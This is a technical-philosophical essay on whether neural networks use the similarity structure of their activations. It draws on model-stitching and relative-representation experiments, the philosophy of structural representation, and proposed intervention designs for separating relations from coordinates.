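| Echo-state network | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.383 | 0.71 |

A recurrent network updates a running summary as it reads each value. An echo-state network does the same with random connections and trains only its last layer. These two forecast about equally well, but one reproduces the data's similarity structure closely and the other hardly at all. The transformer and the feed-forward network have similar cosines, but their errors differ by a factor of almost 80. Reproducing much of the data's similarity structure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good forecasts. The researchers left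 recurrent networks out of the stitching test because their decoders also need the running summary, which other encoders don't supply.

### Whether small mismatches accumulate

A simple model shows when they should. Let eₜ be the error after t steps, δ the new error that the join adds at each step, and g the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks from one step to the next:

eₜ₊₁ = g eₜ + δ.

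Suppose each step of a task multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error δ = 0.01. If g = 0.9, the error levels off at 0.1, however long the task lasts. If g = 1.1, it passes 11 after 50 steps. Whether existing errors shrink or grow at each step therefore matters more than the number of steps.

CarRacing fits the first case. The controller steers back when the car drifts, so a mismatch at every one of 1,000 steps lowers the score by only a few per cent. LunarLander looks more like the second case, but its low scores don't prove that errors accumulated, because a single wrong action near the ground can also make a landing fail.

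Accumulated error is a less convincing explanation in Pong. Each point starts a new rally, so small random errors should give many middling scores. Near-total wins and losses suggest that some pairs of encoder and controller repeat the same mistake in rally after rally.

The forecasting decoders with a repeated step are the clearest case where errors may accumulate inside a network. They multiply the activation by the same matrix 50 times before producing the forecast. If the matrix stretches some direction by 5 per cent, an error in that direction grows more than elevenfold. These decoders had the largest errors, up to 9.5. But transformer decoders with the same kind of repeated step had errors between 0.08 and 1.24 across both kinds of input, so repetition alone doesn't explain the largest errors.

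The cases compare as follows.

| Case | What follows the join | Method | Can later steps correct an error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 14 frozen layers | Affine map | Not tested, since each prediction starts from correct text | Loss 11% higher |
| Text from another model's prediction head | One layer, up to 128 times | Affine map | Partly | Coherent only for similar pairs |
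| CarRacing, grass colours | Short controller, up to 1,000 times | Affine or orthogonal map | Yes | 97% of the whole agents' score |
| LunarLander, normal gravity | Short controller, many times | Affine or orthogonal map | Not near the ground | 8 to 52, against 192 to 221 |
| Pong | Short controller, many times | Relative representations | Not once the ball is missed | 1, against 21 |
| Transformer forecasters | Transformer decoder, once | Relative representations | No | Error nearly nine times higher |

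The differences among these results correspond more closely to tolerance for error than to depth or the number of steps. The type of map also matters. In CarRacing, where both methods were tested on the same tasks, the fitted map usually did better than relative representations, as it did for classifiers.

A direct test of whether errors accumulate would be to run a stitched agent on frames recorded from an unstitched one and count how often the two choose the same action. If they nearly always agree but the stitched agent still fails when it plays, small errors are building up or occurring at critical moments. If they often disagree on the recorded frames, the map itself is poor.

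## Whether success shows that the network itself uses the relations

A relative decoder can classify photographs from cosine similarities almost as well as an ordinary decoder can from raw activations. This may suggest that the original network also works from similarities. The inference has three steps:

1. A new decoder does the task well with only the similarities, so they contain enough information for it.
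2. Each activation determines its similarities to a fixed set of anchors, so the original later layers receive that information too.
3. The original later layers therefore rely on the similarities.

The first two steps are sound, but the third doesn't follow, because the activation also contains the information in other forms. A place has a latitude and longitude as well as a distance to each of ten cities. One navigator learning to find places from the ten distances is no evidence that another, who has only ever had latitude and longitude, uses distances.

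Philosophers call the part of a system that takes in a representation and acts on it the *consumer*. A relative decoder is a new consumer trained to work with similarities, so its success is evidence about that decoder. Model stitching keeps the original consumer, the later layers of the end network, but a fitted map converts its input into the coordinates those layers normally receive. Unlike either method, rotating the representation gives the original later layers the right relations in unfamiliar coordinates. Most frozen layers then fail, so they don't depend on the similarities alone. The relations might still contribute to a network's success, and philosophers debating whether brains contain maps have proposed a test for this.

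### Resemblance as a cause of success

A *structural representation* is an internal structure that represents something by sharing its pattern of relations, as a map does. In a language model, the distances between the activations for city names might match the distances between the cities. Such matches are easy to find, so many philosophers also require the system to use the match. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this requirement to language models and concludes that a match could give their activations real-world content only if it helps explain how the models succeed at a task.

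These accounts compare activations with the world, whereas stitching compares two networks. In both cases, we still have to ask whether the relations among activations affect later processing.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, give "exploit" a causal meaning. They adopt the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, under which resemblance causes success if changing the degree of resemblance and nothing else would, in some circumstances, change the degree of success.

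Their main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region whose *place cells* fire at particular locations. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, so the pattern of co-activation resembles the layout of the rat's surroundings. If a rat that has learned a maze exploits this resemblance, distorting the pattern should make the rat worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect this to hold only within limits, because an overly detailed map takes a lot of resources to use.

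The experiment changes only the map, so one could say that the map's own structure is the cause and that resemblance adds nothing. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map determines what the rat does, but the rat's success also depends on the maze. If we altered the maze to match the distorted map, the rat would still find the food.

They contrast the rat with a thermostat, whose metal strip bends as the temperature changes. Similar temperatures give similar shapes, but the thermostat does not depend on this resemblance. It would still work if the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly.

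However, the two thought experiments differ in whether the part that uses the representation can change. The rest of the rat's brain stays the same when the map is distorted, whereas the thermostat's switch is adjusted so that each new shape has the right effect. If we could rewire the rest of the rat's brain just as freely, the rat might cope with a distorted map too. In a network, the later layers can likewise be frozen or adjusted, and the two choices can give opposite results.

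Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes a stricter version of the test that weakens only the relations between internal states and keeps each state matched to the right thing in the world. Artiga imagines a cell in a cricket's ear that fires 50 times faster when a bat is calling. The cricket would escape just as well if the cell fired 100 times faster, so the ratio between the two rates doesn't matter. According to Artiga, philosophers who point to resemblances between neural networks and the world still have to show that weakening the relations in this way harms performance.

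### One activation at a time

The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that a system uses a relation between internal states only if its later processing is sensitive to that relation. In a reply to critics in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he explains that responding systematically to each state is not enough. For example, similar honeybee dances indicate similar directions to food, but a bee can follow one dance without comparing it with any other. By contrast, a face-recognition system that measures the distance between the activations for two photographs does respond to a relation.

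It can be hard to tell from recordings which kind of system we have. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes three ways in which a rat might use its place cells:

- It could store a list of pairs of places between which it has travelled.
- It could run through chains of co-activating cells and use the time each step takes as a measure of distance.
- It could let activity spread through one large pattern that covers most of its surroundings.

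Shea agrees that only the second and third use the co-activation relation to represent distance, and that much of the evidence about place cells also fits the first.

An ordinary image classifier doesn't compare inputs while it runs. We can conclude this without an experiment, because the later layers receive only the activation of the photograph being classified. If we left that activation alone and moved the activations for all the other photographs, the photograph's similarities to the others would change, but the classifier's answer for it would stay the same.

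Attention in transformers does compare activations, though usually those of tokens within one input. A relative decoder also meets Shea's requirement, since its input consists of similarities to the anchors. It clearly uses relations, but only because the experimenters built it that way.

### Activations that never occur together

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that a set of activations can't be a structural representation at all. Facchin works with four conditions, taken from earlier work by Gładziejewski:

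1. The internal structure resembles its target.
2. The resemblance guides the system's actions.
3. It can do so when the target is absent.
4. The system can detect its own representational errors.

Facchin's argument concerns the first condition. The parts of a physical structure have to exist at the same time, as the marks on a paper map do. But an *activation space* is the set of all the responses that a group of neurons could give, and the group can give only one at a time because a neuron can't have two firing rates at once. The researcher's table of similarities isn't in the brain either, so there is no physical structure that could resemble anything.

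One reply is to follow Shea and define a structural representation as a collection of representations, so its parts need not form a single object. Facchin answers that a collection is abstract, whereas the working parts of a brain are concrete.

A better reply, at least for artificial networks, is that a system can store traces of past activations and compare the current one with them. A relative decoder uses stored anchor activations, and a transformer keeps the keys of earlier tokens in memory. These traces exist at the same time as the current activation, so they satisfy Facchin's requirement.

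An ordinary classifier stores weights but no activations. Facchin argues that connections between neurons cannot be structural representations, because each connection contributes to many contents and each content is spread over many connections. This argument is less convincing for a classifier's last layer, where each class has its own list of weights.

Whether the network uses the relations between activations depends on whether anything compares them. It also isn't enough for the activations to exist at the same time. Computers often process photographs in batches, so dozens of activations may be in memory together while the classifier handles each one separately.

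Facchin allows that the similarities among responses might still have another role, which is to determine what each response represents.

### Sharing content without using relations

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) defends a view of this kind in response to a dispute about Paul Churchland's theory that a concept's meaning depends on its position in activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that positions in two networks are comparable only if the axes have the same meaning in both, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Laakso and Cottrell reply that two points represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces, whatever the axes mean.

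To show that different networks can meet this condition, they trained small networks to sort light measurements from coloured samples into five colours. They encoded the measurements in four ways and trained five networks on each encoding. They computed the distance between every pair of hidden activations in each network and correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 across three of the encodings. The fourth encoding only numbered the samples, in an order grouped by colour, and the networks trained on it matched the others somewhat less well.

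Some of this agreement was already present in the inputs. The distances between inputs in two of the encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other before any training. The networks also learned the same five labels, and separating the same five groups produces some correlation by itself.

Even perfect agreement would not show how the later layers work. If relations fix what activations mean, two networks can share content even if their later layers respond to each activation separately. This view also has an odd consequence for the XOR networks studied by Theiss and colleagues. These networks can compute the same function with nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, so their hidden activations would have different contents even though the networks do the same thing.

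In neuroscience, too, it is risky to infer that two systems share a mechanism because they share a similarity structure. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such inferences could explain contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

### Relations to weights

The later layers may use how an activation lies relative to their stored weights, a position between "the later layers use similarities" and "the later layers use absolute coordinates". A linear readout depends on w·x, a relation between the weights and the activation that stays the same if both rotate together. On this view, the exact coordinates don't matter in themselves. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation in language models, makes the related point that a rotated representation can still implement the same algorithm, and adds that a direction can remain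 stable yet have no causal role.

This position is correct for any linear readout, so it gives little support to the original inference. It would be equally true of two networks whose similarity structures had nothing in common, so a successful stitch or swap is no evidence for it. It also doesn't extend to a rotation just before a ReLU, because later weights can't always undo that rotation.

With a suitable penalty during training, w is a weighted sum of training activations, so w·x adds up similarities to the training examples. This describes how the weights arose, but it doesn't close the gap, because stored weights don't change when the activations for the training examples do. A relative decoder is different because we can recompute its anchors after every change to the encoder.

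### Separating relations from coordinates

A decisive experiment would vary the relations and the coordinates independently. A rotation can change every coordinate while preserving the relations, but we can't change the relations while keeping the coordinates fixed, because the coordinates determine the relations. Any change to the relations must also move some activations, and any effect could come from their new positions.

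Adjusting the weights avoids this problem. The table shows the effect for the running example, where x = (4, 3), the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rule outputs yes if its score is positive. The relative decoder recomputes the anchors after each edit and outputs yes if x has a larger cosine with the first anchor than with the second.

| Edit to all activations | Cosines of x with the anchors | Score with stored weights (1, −1) | Score with adjusted weights | Relative decoder |
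|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.60 | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | yes |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.80, 0.60 | −7 (no) | 1 (yes), weights (1, 1) | yes |
| Second coordinate tripled | 0.41, 0.91 | −5 (no) | 1 (yes), weights (1, −1/3) | no |

The stored weights fail after both edits, so we can't tell from their failures whether the relations mattered. With adjusted weights, the score stays at 1 whether or not the cosines change, while the relative decoder's answer does depend on the cosines.

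The same adjustment works for any invertible matrix applied just before a linear layer, and everything after that layer stays the same, however many nonlinear layers follow. So in an ordinary classifier, the relations among activations make no difference to the output if we hold the activations' relations to the weights fixed.

A weaker claim, still open, is that with the weights frozen, edits that distort the relations harm performance more than equally large edits that preserve them.

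1. Use the network's own later layers and keep them frozen. Facchin describes a study by Hartmann and colleagues, who connected infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' brains. Some rats had the sensors connected in an order that matched the area's layout, and others had them in a scrambled order. All of them learned the task, though the scrambled order slowed learning. If the later layers can learn too, a good final score can't show whether they originally relied on the arrangement.
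2. Match the two kinds of edit in how far they move each activation and in how unusual the results are for the later layers. Otherwise, a distortion may do more harm simply because it is larger or stranger.
3. Apply several strengths of each edit, and check whether the loss follows the change in relations or the distance moved.
4. Adjust the next layer's weights to undo each edit. Performance should return exactly, which confirms that the edit destroyed no information.
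5. In networks that compare activations, as attention does, leave one activation fixed and move the others. This changes its relations without changing its coordinates.

Even a clear difference at the third step might not be an effect of the relations, because a network's weights may make it less sensitive to movement in some directions than in others. Repeating the test with several rotations and distortions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

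### The closest existing experiments

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama calculates with cyclic concepts, says researchers have done little to show that the geometry of activations plays a causal role in behaviour. Several recent designs meet some of the requirements above.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) edits the geometry directly. The researchers changed the angles between two subspaces of 12 image networks' responses to 18,000 images, without changing the images or the networks' weights. They kept the average training response fixed and limited other distortions. This is close to an intervention on relations, but the researchers measured its effect with separately fitted decoders, so the new-consumer objection still applies.

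*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) keeps the old consumer. The researchers give a model one prompt, replace the activation at the last input token with a transformed version, and let the model's own later layers continue. They fit the transformation to imitate the effect of a second prompt. It comes in five increasingly flexible forms:

- a shift
- a rigid map with uniform scaling
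- a rigid map with separate scaling for each axis
- an affine map
- a nonlinear map

The first two forms preserve the relative distances between activations, and the other three can change them. Comparing the second form with the third does not isolate the relations, because a more flexible map also brings each activation closer to the one the second prompt would produce, so coordinates and relations change together. The later layers can also use the earlier tokens, which keep their original activations.

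*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface on which they normally lie and tracks how the model's behaviour changes. It attributes the erratic effects of ordinary steering to the assumption that this surface is flat. The results link the surface's shape to behaviour in an unmodified model. However, steering moves an activation within an existing arrangement without changing that arrangement. Ordinary steering also follows a straight path that leaves the region in which the later layers learned to work, and this could explain the erratic effects even if the network does not use the relations.

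Other interventions show that categories can be clearly separated in a model's activations yet have little effect on its output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studies how models separate numbers by digit count. Changing activations along the category direction at layers 5 and 8 shifted the model's confidence by up to 0.62. At layers 16 to 27, where the categories were most distinct, the shift was only 0.01 to 0.06. The model may already have passed the information to other tokens by then.

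*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) locates the effective geometry in later layers instead, where activations that point in similar directions lead to similar next-token predictions. The activations' relations to weights could explain much of this, since a linear readout gives similar scores to similar activations without comparing them with each other.

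Of these designs, the prompting experiment would need the fewest changes. The researchers could replace the fitted maps with rotations and distortions of equal size, apply them at every token, and keep the later layers frozen.
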